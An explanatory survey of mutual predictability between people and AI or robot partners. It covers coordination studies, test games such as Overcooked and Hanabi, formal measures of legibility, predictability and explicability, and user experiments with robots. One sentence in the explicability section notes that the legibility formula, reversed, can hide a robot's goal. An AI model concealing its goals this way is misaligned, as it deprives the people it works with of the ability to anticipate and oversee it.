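# Mutual Predictability Between Humans and AI Partners

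## Why joint work depends on predicting each other

Partners in joint work are mutually predictable when each can anticipate the other's actions well enough to plan its own. The idea comes from the study of human teams. Engineers and psychologists later applied it to machines that work alongside people, and machine learning researchers now draw on it in experiments where an AI agent has to cooperate with an unfamiliar partner.

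Two people who are both willing to give way can still block each other if neither can predict which way the other will step. Suppose they meet in a corridor with room for both. One steps towards the window, the other does the same, both correct themselves at the same moment, and they are face to face again. Johnson (2019), in *The Colliding Reciprocal Dance Problem*, calls this a reciprocal dance. It is only a nuisance for pedestrians, but it can cause a fatal collision between two cars because they cannot stop or swerve instantly.

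Honma, Koyama and Kawamura (2015), in *Hesitant avoidance while walking*, reproduced the dance in a laboratory. They had 17 pairs of strangers walk towards each other in time with a beat and then get past one another in a short free zone. In half of the trials the walkers chose their own side, and in the other half the experimenter told each walker beforehand which side to take. When walkers chose for themselves, they started towards one side and then had to switch in 57 of 272 cases, counting each walker in each trial as a case. When the sides were assigned, this happened in none of the 272 cases. Extra room did not help. The worst trials combined the longer free zone (two metres instead of 20 centimetres) with synchronised steps and different starting feet.

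In both halves of the experiment, the walkers wanted to get past each other quickly without touching, so a conflict of goals cannot explain the difference. Fixing the sides also removed the need to choose one, which complicates the comparison a little. But that choice is hard only because the right side depends on what the other person is about to do.

Two people walking toward each other usually pass without trouble, partly because their movements show which way they intend to go. In *Quantifying mutual hesitation and identifying kinematic predictors in near-collision avoidance in walking* (Sato, Keck and Cañal-Bruland, 2026), 45 pairs in Germany chose which side to pass on, and mutual hesitation occurred in only 8 to 9% of encounters. In the smooth encounters, the two walkers' heads had turned further apart than in the hesitant ones in the last few tenths of a second before either person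 swerved.

The other part is convention. A convention is one of several equally workable ways to coordinate, such as keeping right or keeping left, and it succeeds only if both partners follow it. In *Experimental study of the behavioural mechanisms underlying self-organization in human crowds*, Moussaïd, Helbing and colleagues (2009) found that people in a corridor in Bordeaux slightly preferred the right when walking round someone standing still, and preferred it much more strongly when both were walking. Pedestrians in Japan prefer the left. A visitor from Tokyo can therefore be as considerate as anyone in Bordeaux and still keep stepping into an oncoming walker's way. *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (2026) describes earlier hallway robots designed to swerve early and to the locally customary side.

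A shared goal is not enough for coordination, and may not even be necessary. Klein, Feltovich and colleagues (2004) give the example of road traffic in *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity*. Drivers are strangers with different destinations and hardly any common aim beyond arriving unhurt. They still coordinate at high speed because brake lights, indicators and the rules of the road let each of them predict what the others will do.

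### What joint activity requires

The same researchers turned this account into a set of demands on machines in a companion article, *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player" in Joint Human-Agent Activity* (Klein, Woods and colleagues, 2004). It begins with four requirements for joint activity among people. The participants must agree to work together (the "Basic Compact"). They must be mutually predictable. They must also be mutually directable, meaning that each can deliberately alter what the others are doing as conditions and priorities change. Finally, they must maintain common ground, the relevant knowledge, beliefs and assumptions they share.

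The Basic Compact is usually tacit, and Klein, Feltovich and colleagues count a reasonable level of predictability among its commitments. They give the example of two drivers. Bob does not know the way home from a party, so he wants to follow Alice. If she agrees, she has to drive more slowly, avoid weaving through traffic, and pass up a shorter but more complicated route, largely so that Bob can follow her easily. If the agreement is unclear, Bob may conclude that Alice is lost after she takes a few side streets, and Alice may conclude that Bob now knows the way after he makes one wrong turn. Either driver may leave the convoy but has to signal this to the other.

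Common ground is perhaps the most important basis for that predictability. A relay runner coming up behind a teammate can just shout "stick", because both know it means to reach back for the baton. Skilled teams build up this shared knowledge through long experience together. Klein, Woods and colleagues observe that bureaucracies with high staff turnover rely on explicit procedures and expectations instead. An AI partner, like a new hire, usually has no history with the person it works with, so its predictability has to come from another source.

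Of the four requirements, the two people in the corridor have a compact, since each is trying to help. They also have a remedy in directability, since either can stop and wave the other through. But for a second or two they cannot predict each other. The chapter on common ground, which builds on Herbert Clark's work on conversation, names four devices that help people predict each other: agreement, convention, precedent and salience. In the corridor, agreement would be a spoken "you take the left", convention the custom of keeping right, and precedent the side the same two people used this morning. Salience would be a trolley against one wall that leaves only one sensible way round.

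### Prediction in both directions

The third of the 2004 article's ten challenges for machines is that the members of a human-agent team must be mutually predictable. People must be able to predict the agent, so its actions should be observable and not capricious. The agent must also observe its human teammates and correctly predict what they will do. A delivery robot meets only half of the challenge if it signals every turn but never notices where people are heading, or if it anticipates their movements but avoids them with manoeuvres they couldn't have predicted.

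People often predict one another by assuming that others see the situation as they do and will react as they would. This often works well enough between people, but Klein, Woods and colleagues warn that it usually doesn't with machines, which may have different sensors and options and need not reach a goal by the steps a person would take. They cite classic studies which found that airline pilots using the most automated flight management systems were sometimes left wondering what the system was doing, why, and what it would do next. The researchers concluded that agents should make their targets, intentions and upcoming actions obvious, and noted that this contradicts common advice to designers that good automation is barely noticeable.

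The article also warns that adapting to a human partner may not make an agent a better teammate. An agent that keeps changing is harder to predict, and the more it takes the initiative in adapting to its operator's working style, the more reluctant the operator may be to adapt in turn. The two halves of the third challenge can therefore conflict, because an agent that predicts people well and acts on its predictions may become harder for them to predict. The article presents this as a possibility, and experiments would be needed to find out how often it happens.

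The 2004 article was pessimistic about how well machines could do their part in joint work. Few agents at the time could interpret a pause or a quickened pace in their operator's work, and the article expected them, at best, to join a team as a young child or a novice might. That assessment applied to the automation of 2004, and the article's requirements for joint work have held up better. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) uses common ground, predictability and directability as the starting point for questionnaires about AI partners. *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026) restates the requirements by saying that people must be able to observe, predict and direct a machine.

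In the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a committee that advised on military uses of AI judged that human-AI teams will outperform people or AI systems working alone only if people can understand and predict the AI's behaviour. It set three more conditions, concerning trust, sound decisions and timely control. This is expert opinion rather than a measurement, but it is consistent with a finding cited in *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* that, on average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. All four of the committee's conditions concern what people can do with the AI, and none covers the AI's ability to predict people.

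Some researchers, including the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman, object to calling AI systems teammates. Shneiderman argues that the term misleads users about what the systems can do, and he prefers terms such as "supertool" that make clear the human is in charge. The National Academies committee rejected his argument, replying that soldiers have long worked with dogs and that members of a team need not be equals. The choice of term matters little for predictability, since a pilot needs to know what the flight management system will do next whether it is considered a colleague or an instrument.

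### Partners who have never practised together

Machine-learning research describes an agent's behaviour as a policy, a rule that gives the agent's action, or the probabilities of its actions, in each situation. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) writes the policy as π(a | τ), the probability that the agent takes action a after a history τ of observations, actions and rewards. Predicting a partner then means having a good estimate of its policy, at least for the situations about to arise.

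Agents often learn their policies by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a score. Training for a two-player game requires a second player, and the easiest one to supply is a copy of the agent itself. This method, called self-play, produced superhuman programs for chess, Go and poker. It is risky in cooperative games because two copies that learn together can settle on any convention that works between them, and their score is the same whether or not a stranger would have guessed that convention.

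Zero-shot coordination means cooperating well with a new partner at the first meeting, without practice or prior agreement. Hu and colleagues imagine several firms that build self-driving cars independently. The firms may agree on a general training method but not on the particular strategies it produces, and their cars then have to cope with each other in traffic. In the strict version of the problem, each partner's policy is already fixed when they meet, and each may assume that the other was also built for such meetings. People do not really satisfy this assumption, although Hu and colleagues include them among the intended partners.

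Ad hoc teamwork is the wider problem of joining teammates one did not train with and whose methods one does not know. The newcomer may learn about its teammates while working with them, and they need not have been designed to work with newcomers. A standard example is a robot that joins an existing group of robots to play soccer. Stone and colleagues posed the problem to other researchers in *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams* (2010), and *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues, 2022) reviews the substantial literature that had developed by then.

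*Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2025) lists the usual assumptions: no prior coordination, no control over the teammates, and teammates who do collaborate. The last assumption satisfies one of the four requirements of joint activity, the Basic Compact. The other two remove most of the directability and much of the common ground. Coordination then depends almost entirely on prediction. This makes these problems a good place to study prediction, though they are harsher than ordinary work, where colleagues can usually stop and talk.

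### Two test games

Much of the experimental work uses one of two games. The first is a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Carroll, Shah and colleagues built it for *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019) because existing test environments did not make coordination difficult enough. Two cooks share a small kitchen laid out on a grid. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, transfer it to a dish and carry it to the serving area. Each soup earns both cooks the same 20 points, and the aim is to serve as many as possible before time runs out. At each step a cook can move in one of four directions, stand still, or "interact" with whatever is in front of it, for example to pick up or put down an onion, but it has no action for speaking.

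Each kitchen poses a different problem. In one, the cooks constantly get in each other's way. In another, neither can finish a soup alone, because the supplies and the pots are on opposite sides of a counter. A third gives each cook a different advantage, and Carroll and colleagues use it to show how a plan goes wrong. One soup is ready, and a second pot still needs an onion. The human is standing near the ready soup and the dishes. Because of the layout, the best plan is for the human to turn round and add the onion while the AI fetches a dish and delivers the soup. But the human is evidently about to pick up a dish. An AI that expects its partner to play perfectly will keep walking towards its own dish dispenser, so both cooks go for dishes and nobody brings the onion.

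Hanabi is a card game for two to five players, who win or lose together. Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019) proposed it as a test for AI in *The Hanabi Challenge* because it requires players to reason about each other's beliefs and intentions. The deck has 50 cards in five colours. Each colour has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and a single 5. The players try to build one stack per colour, in order from 1 to 5, for a maximum of 25 points. All players hold their cards facing outwards, so they see everyone's hand except their own.

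On each turn a player does one of three things:

- **Hint:** point out to one teammate all of that teammate's cards of a chosen colour or a chosen rank. This uses up one of eight shared information tokens.
- **Discard:** throw a card away, which recovers a token, and draw a new one.
- **Play:** put a card on the table. If it does not fit any stack, the team loses one of its three lives, and losing all three brings the score to zero.

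A team can give at most 29 hints in a game, too few to identify every card it needs. Players therefore have to read more into a hint than its literal content. If a teammate points out a single red card and had no other reason to mention it, the card is probably playable now.

Experienced players go further, with a move called a finesse. Suppose Anna tells Carl that one of his cards is a 2. It is the red 2, which can't be played correctly while the red stack is empty, but Carl will assume it is the white 2 the team needs and play it. Ben, whose turn comes before Carl's, foresees the mistake and wonders why Anna would cause it. The only sensible explanation is that Ben holds the red 1, most likely as his newest card. He plays that card without having seen it, Carl's red 2 then fits, and the team scores two points from one hint. The move works only because Anna can predict what Carl will infer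 from her hint and what Ben will infer from Carl's expected mistake.

The difficulty in Hanabi is working out what an action means. In Overcooked, players can see everything but still have to work out who does what. People handle this by thinking in tasks, such as fetching an onion, filling a pot or serving a soup. *Implicitly Aligning Humans and Autonomous Agents through Shared Task Abstractions* (2025) observes that human players usually synchronise at this level rather than step by step. The agent in that paper also chooses among such tasks, and *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (2026) lists twelve options for it, including picking up an onion, serving soup and waiting.

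Such a list is a task representation, the way an agent divides a task into goals, subtasks and relevant features. An agent that learns from the score alone may end up with a very different representation, or one that nobody can identify, and may still serve more soup with a copy of itself than any human pair. Should an AI partner divide up the work in a way that people can follow even if the team serves less soup, and how much less would be acceptable?

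## Predictable, legible and explicable behaviour: the formal definitions

What a person has to infer about an AI partner depends on what they already know. Someone who has asked a robot for the green cup knows its goal and only has to predict how its arm will get there. Someone clearing a table beside the robot may not know which of two cups it is reaching for, and has to work that out early enough to take the other one. Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, argued that moving as people expect and making intentions clear are separate properties that often contradict each other. Roboticists had tended to assume that a robot with the first property would also have the second.

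*Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2014) defines predictable behaviour as matching what an observer who knows the goal would expect, and legible behaviour as letting an observer who does not know the goal infer it quickly and confidently. The word "legible" comes from handwriting, which the paper uses to illustrate the difference. Friends who open someone's diary expect that person's everyday scrawl, not the careful hand the person uses for notes that others have to read.

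Psychologists had already described the two inferences behind these properties. Legibility helps people infer the goal from the action, as when they see someone pour beans into a grinder and infer that the goal is coffee. Predictability helps them infer the action from the goal, as when they know that someone wants coffee and expect the beans to go into the grinder.

### One cost function, two inferences

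Both definitions assume that people expect an agent to reach its goal efficiently. Psychologists call this the principle of rational action, and there is evidence that people expect it of robots too. The definitions express efficiency as a cost function C, which assigns a number to every path. The lower the number, the more sensible the path looks to the observer. If people expect a hand to go straight to an object, C can be the length of the path. C is part of the robot's observer model, which is its model of how a person draws inferences from its behaviour. C describes what the person expects, which may have little to do with how much energy the motors use.

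The most predictable path to a goal G is the one with the lowest cost. But a path a few millimetres off would hardly astonish anyone, so Dragan and Srinivasa give every path some probability, which falls exponentially as the cost rises:

P(path | G) ∝ exp(−C[path])

The right-hand side also serves as the predictability score.

An observer who does not know the goal has to reason backwards. Suppose a hand has moved from its start S to a point Q. Bayes' rule gives the probability that it is heading for G:

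P(G | S→Q) ∝ P(S→Q | G) · P(G)

P(G) is the prior, the probability that the observer gave to G before anything moved. P(S→Q | G) is the probability of this opening movement if G really is the goal. To find it, one takes all the paths from S to G, weights each by its probability, and works out what share of the total weight belongs to paths that begin with the movement from S to Q. There are infinitely many such paths, so Dragan and Srinivasa approximate each sum by the contribution of the cheapest path, times a constant that later cancels. The result is the goal-inference formula:

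P(G | S→Q) = (1/Z) · P(G) · exp(−C[S→Q] − V_G(Q)) / exp(−V_G(S))

C[S→Q] is the cost of the movement so far. V_G(Q) is the lowest possible cost of going from Q to G, and V_G(S) is the lowest possible cost of going from S to G. The fraction therefore compares the lowest-cost trip to G that begins with the observed movement to the lowest-cost trip overall. It equals 1 if the movement lies on the lowest-cost path, and any detour makes it smaller. Z is the number that makes the probabilities of all the goals add up to 1.

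A legible path keeps the probability of the true goal, G*, as high as possible, above all early on, since any movement reveals its goal by arriving. The legibility score is a weighted average over time:

Legibility[path] = ∫ P(G* | S→path(t)) · f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt

The integrals run over the duration T of the movement. The weight f(t) can be T − t, which falls from T at the start to zero at the end.

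### When the two properties conflict

The formula also shows when a predictable movement is legible. The cost already spent, C[S→Q], is the same whichever goal the observer has in mind, so it cancels. With two equally likely goals, R on the right and O on the left, what remains is

ln [P(R | S→Q) / P(O | S→Q)] = [V_R(S) − V_R(Q)] − [V_O(S) − V_O(Q)]

Each bracket measures progress, which is how much the movement has reduced the cost of reaching that goal. The observer favours R to the extent that the hand has made more progress towards R than towards O. The lowest-cost path makes the most progress towards R per unit of cost. But if O lies in nearly the same direction, the hand makes almost as much progress towards O, and the observer learns little.

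In this example with invented numbers, a hand starts at (0, 0) and reaches for the right-hand object, at (1, 4). Another object is at (−1, 4), and the observer considers the two equally likely goals. The cost of a path is five times its length, where 5 is a sharpness factor that sets how strongly a detour counts against a goal in the observer's mind.

On the straight path, the hand reaches (0.25, 1). It began 4.12 units from each object and is now 3.09 from the object on the right and 3.25 from the one on the left. The difference in progress is 0.16 units, or 0.79 after multiplication by 5, so the observer gives the object on the right a probability of 1 / (1 + exp(−0.79)), or about 0.69. If the hand instead swings out to (1, 1) first, the distances are 3.00 and 3.61, the difference grows to 0.61 units, and the probability rises to about 0.95. This whole path is 4.41 units long, about 7%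 longer than the straight path's 4.12. For an observer who already knew the goal, its predictability score would be only 23% of the straight path's.

The conflict disappears if the objects are far enough apart. If the left-hand object is moved to (−4, 1), still 4.12 units from the start, the straight movement to (0.25, 1) already gives the right-hand object a probability of 0.997, and exaggerating the movement would add almost nothing. The two properties also coincide for the middle object in a row of three. A swing to either side would suggest the neighbour on that side, so the straight path is the most legible. Obstacles can make the conflict worse. In one scene that Dragan and Srinivasa simulated, the legible path ran much closer to an obstacle than an observer would expect, because moving that way distinguished the true goal from the other one.

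To test whether these scores match people's judgments, the researchers recruited 432 people online and showed them videos in which a dot, a two-armed robot called HERB or a human reached for one of two objects that stood close together. They cropped out the human's head so that the eyes would not reveal the goal. Some participants imagined the path beforehand and rated how well the movement matched it. Others stopped the video as soon as they knew the goal. The legible movements helped people guess the goal, with an average score of 6.75 on a scale that rewards early correct answers, against 5.73 for the predictable movements and 2.5 expected from random guessing. Movements with higher predictability scores came closer to what people had imagined by 0.8 points out of seven, but this did not hold for HERB. Both effects were small.

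HERB's result points to the weak spot in the theory. The formulas take C as given, but people who face an unfamiliar machine do not share one idea of what counts as efficient. When the researchers asked five more people how they thought the robot would reach for the bottle, each gave a different answer. One thought the hand was so big that it would have to come from the side to avoid knocking over the other object, another expected the arm to move one joint at a time, and a third thought HERB would grasp the bottle from above. Dragan and Srinivasa suggest that the robot could learn C from demonstrations by its observer, or that people could get used to the robot, and they expect some of each to be needed.

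### Limits on exaggeration

Suppose the hand in the illustration swings out much further, to (3, 1). The probability of the right-hand object rises to 0.999, but the path is 64% longer than the straight one, and at (3, 1) the hand has made only half as much progress towards its object as it had at (0.25, 1). The probability still rises because the hand is further from the left-hand object than when it started.

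In *Generating Legible Motion*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2013) describe an algorithm that produces legible movements. It starts from the most predictable path and bends it, step by step, in whichever direction raises the legibility score. The algorithm ended up exaggerating movements, a classic animators' technique, without being programmed to. The researchers also proved that in some scenes with two goals, pushing the path further from the wrong goal always raises the score a little more, so the path can become arbitrarily unpredictable.

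The fault lies in the observer model, which allows for no explanation except the goals on its list. A person who sees an arm swing far out to one side may decide that the robot has broken down or is after something else altogether. Dragan and Srinivasa therefore put a ceiling on the cost:

maximise Legibility[path], subject to C[path] ≤ β

They call the set of paths below this ceiling a trust region, because only there can one trust the legibility score.

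To find out where the region ends, they made seven versions of a dot's movement towards one of two goals. One was the predictable path, and the others had ceilings (β) of 10, 20, 40, 80, 160 and 320. Each participant watched one slow, 28-second video and stopped it when they felt sure of the goal. In the 297 usable responses, legibility rose up to β = 40 and then levelled off, although the researchers had expected it to fall at the highest ceilings.

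The individual responses suggested a reason. At β = 320, people either guessed almost at once or waited until the end, so the measure missed what happened in between. In a follow-up, 90 people saw the first half of a movement, guessed the goal and rated their confidence. Confidence and success were higher at β = 40 than on the predictable path or at β = 320. People who saw the β = 320 path were also much more inclined to believe the dot was heading for neither goal.

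Exaggeration therefore seems to help up to a point and then confuse observers, although the evidence for the confusion comes from a smaller experiment that the researchers designed after the main one failed to show it. The figure of 40 applies only to that scene and cost function, so designers would have to find β again for each task, and perhaps for each observer.

### From movements to plans

In much joint work, the partners already know the goal but need to know what the other will do next. Both cooks in Overcooked, for example, know that they are making soup. Fisac, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Plans that Predict Themselves*, asked how a robot's first few actions could reveal the rest of its plan. In their example, a household robot picks up a knife. If it acts legibly, the person cooking with it can tell that it is going to slice vegetables, and if its behaviour is also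 what they call t-predictable, the person can tell in which order it will slice them.

A plan is t-predictable to the extent that an observer who knows the goal G and has seen the first t actions can guess all the others:

t-predictability = P(rest | S, G, first t actions) = exp(−k · c(rest)) / Σ exp(−k · c(possible rest))

Here c(rest) is the cost of the remaining actions, the sum covers every possible way of finishing from that point, and k is a sharpness factor like the 5 in the reaching example. Suppose k is 1 and there are two ways to finish. The observer gives the lower-cost one a probability of 0.55 if the costs are 6.0 and 6.2, and 0.95 if they are 6 and 9. When t = 0, the observer has seen nothing yet, and the definition reduces to ordinary predictability.

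A legible robot has a fixed goal and looks for a beginning that conveys it. A t-predictable robot can also choose an ending that is easy to convey. In one of the researchers' examples, a robot has to visit five targets. The shortest route begins at target 5, which makes target 4 the obvious next stop but leaves the order of targets 1, 2 and 3 open. If the robot begins at target 1, people can guess that 2, 3, 4 and 5 will follow. By the same reasoning, a robot that can take either of two passages should choose the narrower one, because it leaves less doubt about the rest of the path.

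Fisac and colleagues tested the formula on 200 people online. They watched a robot visit none, one or two of its five or six targets, then clicked on the remaining targets in the order they expected. The formula's probabilities correlated closely with how often people were right (r = 0.87). People generally predicted best when the robot had planned for the number of targets they had seen. After seeing two targets, however, they did not predict the robot that had planned for t = 2 significantly better than the one that had planned for t = 1. The researchers also chose layouts for which the theory predicted a marked gain, so the gain may be smaller in an average task.

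This formula has the same gap as the one for legibility. It omits the cost of the first t actions, so the robot can waste effort on them. The robot that planned for t = 2 often opened with moves that looked irrational, and some participants found it misleading even though it made the rest of the plan easier to guess. Fisac and colleagues suspect that a weighted mixture of several values of t would work best. In their small study of people working with a physical robot, the version that planned for t = 1 led to more successes than one that took the shortest route.

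### Explicability and the observer's doubts

The definitions so far assume that the observer has a correct model of the agent and lacks only its goal or its next steps. But real people may be wrong about what a robot can do or what it is for. Behaviour is explicable when it fits the observer's model of the agent and so does not surprise the observer. Earlier work measured explicability as the distance, for example the difference in cost, between what the agent did and the closest plan the observer would expect. A smaller distance means more explicable behaviour.

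*A Unifying Bayesian Formulation of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2021) derives explicability, legibility and predictability from a single account. The observer holds several hypotheses about the agent, each covering its goals, abilities and costs, and updates their probabilities as the agent acts. An extra hypothesis, M₀, covers the possibility that the agent is unlike anything the observer had in mind. M₀ starts with a low prior and gives every behaviour the same small likelihood, as if the agent acted at random. Its probability stays low as long as some ordinary hypothesis fits the agent's behaviour, and rises sharply when none does.

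Each property is then a probability that the observer holds after seeing the beginning of the behaviour:

- Explicability is 1 − P(M₀ | beginning), the probability that at least one of the ordinary hypotheses is right.
- Legibility is the total probability of those ordinary hypotheses that include the agent's true goal (or whatever other feature the agent needs to convey).
- Predictability is P(actual rest | beginning), averaged over all the hypotheses.

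The older definitions follow when their assumptions are restored. If M₀ has a prior of zero, the observer can never suspect a mistake, and the result is legibility as Dragan and colleagues defined it. If there is also only one hypothesis and it is true, the result is t-predictability. If there is one hypothesis that may be false, together with M₀, the result is the older version of explicability.

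Sreedharan and colleagues give the example of an office robot that can move left, right and down but never up, and cannot return to a square. Its manager believes it is fetching either coffee or mail, and it is fetching coffee. A path that is optimal for both errands is explicable but not legible, while one that is optimal only for coffee is both explicable and legible. The robot can also start with five odd steps that are neither. Going down the corridor is then the most likely continuation for either errand, so the rest of the route is predictable even though the manager still doesn't know which errand it serves. The robot can also make a long detour that puts the mail permanently out of reach. This is highly legible by the older definition, since coffee is the only goal left, but in the Bayesian account the manager may well conclude that the robot is doing something else.

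The same thing happens in the reaching example. Suppose each object has a prior of 0.49 and M₀ has a prior of 0.02. Suppose also that, under M₀, every movement is one-twentieth as likely as the ideal movement towards an object is when that object is the goal.

| Hand passes through | Extra path length | Right-hand object, without M₀ | Right-hand object, with M₀ | Probability of M₀ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
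| (0.25, 1) | 0% | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.001 |
| (1, 1) | 7% | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| (3, 1) | 64% | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.999 |

The modest swing works as well as before, but the wide one now fails completely. The cost needs no separate limit, because the observer's doubts already limit it. The practical difficulty remains, though, because the designer no longer needs to know β but does need to know how readily a particular person starts to doubt.

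Since the probabilities add up to 1, any probability M₀ gains is lost by the true goal, so inexplicable behaviour cannot be legible. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues tested this claim in an earlier version of the work, *A Bayesian Account of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction* (2020). They showed people a robot's path on a map with coffee and mail, and told them it might have other tasks. When the path was a detour that ruled out the mail, 27 of 30 people answered that neither was the robot's goal. When the path was explicable, 28 of 31 correctly named the coffee. However, the maps also showed a plant and a rubbish bin, so some of the 27 may have had a specific third errand in mind rather than a general doubt about the robot.

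The account also predicts that a detour will surprise people more if the robot has passed up many better paths. Twenty-two people rated similar plans on two maps, from 0 (completely expected) to 10 (completely surprising). The average was 8.2 on the map with more good alternatives and 7.6 on the other, a small difference in the predicted direction (p = 0.04). In another test, with 63 people, a path that fitted both errands was about as surprising as one that fitted only the coffee errand. This agrees with the theory, in which an explicable path does not need a single explanation. However, with groups of about 30, the test could easily have missed a modest difference.

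A robot can be explicable even when the observer's beliefs are false, because it only has to act as the observer expects. The legibility formula, with its sign changed, can be used to hide a goal. The account also assumes that observers do not expect the robot to consider their beliefs. People who know that a robot exaggerates to communicate may accept a detour that would otherwise look like a fault. To allow for this, the robot's model of the observer would have to include what the observer believes about that model, and reasoning about such nested beliefs quickly becomes hard.

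Most of these definitions also assume that the observer sees everything and that actions always have their intended effect. *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability* (Lepers, Thomas and Buffet, 2025) drops both assumptions. Guessing a whole plan makes little sense when chance can affect the outcome, so the observer predicts only the next action or the next state. The agent's penalty at each step is the probability that a sensible prediction would be wrong. The agent also keeps track of what the observer can see, so it may prefer a route partly because the observer has a better view of it.

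### Legible agents in teams

Nearly all of this work involves one agent and one observer. Faria, Melo and Paiva (2025), in *Teammates, Am I Clear?*, extended legible decisions to teams whose members each act for themselves. An agent that takes action a in situation x while pursuing objective n earns a legible reward:

r_leg(x, a) = P(objective n | x, a) ∝ P(x, a | objective n) · P(objective n)

Unlike the formula for reaching movements, this one depends only on the current situation and action, so a teammate who missed the earlier moves can still draw the inference. In a team, the value of an action depends on what everyone else does, so training has two stages. First, all the agents learn to do the task together as well as possible. Then the agents meant to be legible learn a new policy using the legible reward, while their teammates keep the old one. After training, each agent acts without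 central control.

The method allows for larger teams, but the researchers tested it on pairs of artificial agents. A leader knew the order in which the pair had to deal with a series of objectives, and a follower had to infer it from the leader's moves. In one task, the pair collected six items of food on a grid, and both agents were needed to pick up each item. On five of the seven grid sizes, pairs with a legible leader finished in significantly fewer steps than pairs whose leader acted optimally, and on the other two they did about equally well. The follower spent less time pursuing the wrong item, which made up for the leader's detours. With a legible leader, the follower identified the next item at most about one step sooner on grids of up to 8 by 8 squares, but about 8 to 17 steps sooner on larger ones, probably because a leader with more room has more ways to show which item it is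 heading for.

These gains depend on the observer. The follower was a program that inferred objectives by Bayes' rule, which is very close to the kind of observer the legible reward is designed for, and a person might interpret the same moves differently.

In the other task, two hunters had to catch seven prey that fled from them. On a 10-by-10 grid, a legible leader cut the average time from about 113 steps to about 90. It saved no time on the two larger grids, and on the largest the follower did not identify the next prey any sooner. Faria and colleagues suspect that a leader that heads straight for its target gives the prey less chance to cluster, and that on a large grid this makes up for the leader being harder to read. They suggest that a leader could act legibly while the prey are scattered and switch to the direct approach once clusters begin to form.

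## What happens when people work beside legible robots

The follower in Faria and colleagues' simulations acted on its best guess at every step. A person who has guessed a robot's goal may hesitate, look again or mistrust the guess, so revealing the goal sooner does not necessarily get the work done sooner. In *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration*, Dragan, Bauman and colleagues (2015) tested whether it does by having 18 people fill tea orders with a two-armed robot.

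For each order, the robot fetched a coloured cup while the participant gathered the matching ingredients from colour-coded bins. The participant could not usefully start before working out which cup the robot was reaching for. Each round had four orders. The first two cups came from the front of the table and the last two from the back, so participants had to guess only on the first and third orders. The two cups stood far apart on the first order, but closer together and further from the robot on the third, where legible motion should help according to the theory.

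Everyone completed one round with each of three kinds of movement. Two were the predictable and legible movements that Dragan and Srinivasa's formulas produce. The third, which the researchers call functional, only had to reach the cup without hitting anything. A standard planning algorithm generated several functional paths by trying random arm positions. The researchers picked the least legible path, so the functional robot was closer to a worst case than to a typical one.

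On the third order, people identified the cup in 33% less time with legible motion than with predictable motion (p = 0.01), and took much longer with functional motion. Seventeen of the 18 were quicker with the legible robot than with the predictable one. On the first order, with the cups far apart, the legible robot had no advantage over the predictable one. The theory predicts both results.

The gain mostly disappeared by the end of the order. Fifteen people had all their ingredients on the tray sooner with the legible robot, but the average time saved over the predictable robot was not significant (p = 0.27). In video recordings, some participants guessed the cup early, began collecting, and then looked back at the robot to check. They might check less as they got used to the robot, but four orders with each kind of movement were too few to find out.

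One participant noticed that the cups came in the same sequence every round and knew the third cup almost immediately, even though the robot was moving functionally. The repeated order let this person predict the robot's goal without a legible movement. Others tried to explain the functional robot's detours. They described it as searching for a cup, and one said that it "tricked me". These people came up with new explanations, which the observer in the Bayesian account cannot do because it can only doubt the ones already on its list.

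### Why people called the legible robot predictable

Participants also rated how well each movement matched what they would have expected if they had known the cup. They tended to rate the legible movement higher, even though the predictable one should score higher by definition. Their ratings of predictability and legibility were closely correlated (r = 0.91), but the functional robot probably inflated the correlation by scoring badly on both. The comments are more informative. Some people called the legible robot's wide swing "direct" or "efficient", and some wrongly said the predictable robot had started towards the wrong cup.

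Dragan and colleagues call this rationalisation, meaning that people come to believe the movement they found easiest to work with is the one they would have expected. To check, they ran an online follow-up with 16 people who did not have to make tea. These participants imagined how the robot would reach for the cup, then watched both movements and chose the closer match. About 70% chose the predictable one. The follow-up also used videos instead of a real robot and asked for a choice instead of ratings, so the missing task may not explain the whole difference.

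If the explanation is right, people's questionnaire answers about whether their robot partner is predictable may mostly reflect whether it was easy to work with. Having them predict what the robot will do is a safer test.

Fisac and colleagues studied t-predictable plans in person with fourteen participants, who each used a phone to steer a toy robot around a floor with five projected targets. A larger robot visited the targets by itself, and the trial failed if it reached the third, fourth or fifth target on its route before the toy did. Participants therefore had to commit to a guess about its route while it was still driving.

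Participants guessed the order correctly more often, and completed more trials, when the robot planned its route to be predictable from the first move than when it took the shortest route. Twelve of the 14 preferred working with the more predictable robot. The study used only four layouts, but the researchers had not picked them to favour their method. In the earlier online experiment, people had predicted the shortest route better than the method's route on some of these layouts.

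The online experiment also showed that people judge a signal by the part of it they see. Participants who saw none of the robot's moves before guessing preferred the shortest route, and those who saw one move preferred the robot that had planned for people to see one. The robot that had planned for people to see two moves annoyed those who saw fewer, one of whom wrote that it "almost seemed like it was trying to trip me up on purpose".

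### Crowded tables

Legible motion steers away from objects the robot is not reaching for. On a crowded table, steering away from one object often means steering towards another. In *Through the Clutter*, Schmidt-Wolf, Becker and colleagues (2024) had 40 people watch real robots reach for either one of five well-spaced objects or one of 20 cluttered ones. The robots stopped partway, and the participants ranked their guesses about the target.

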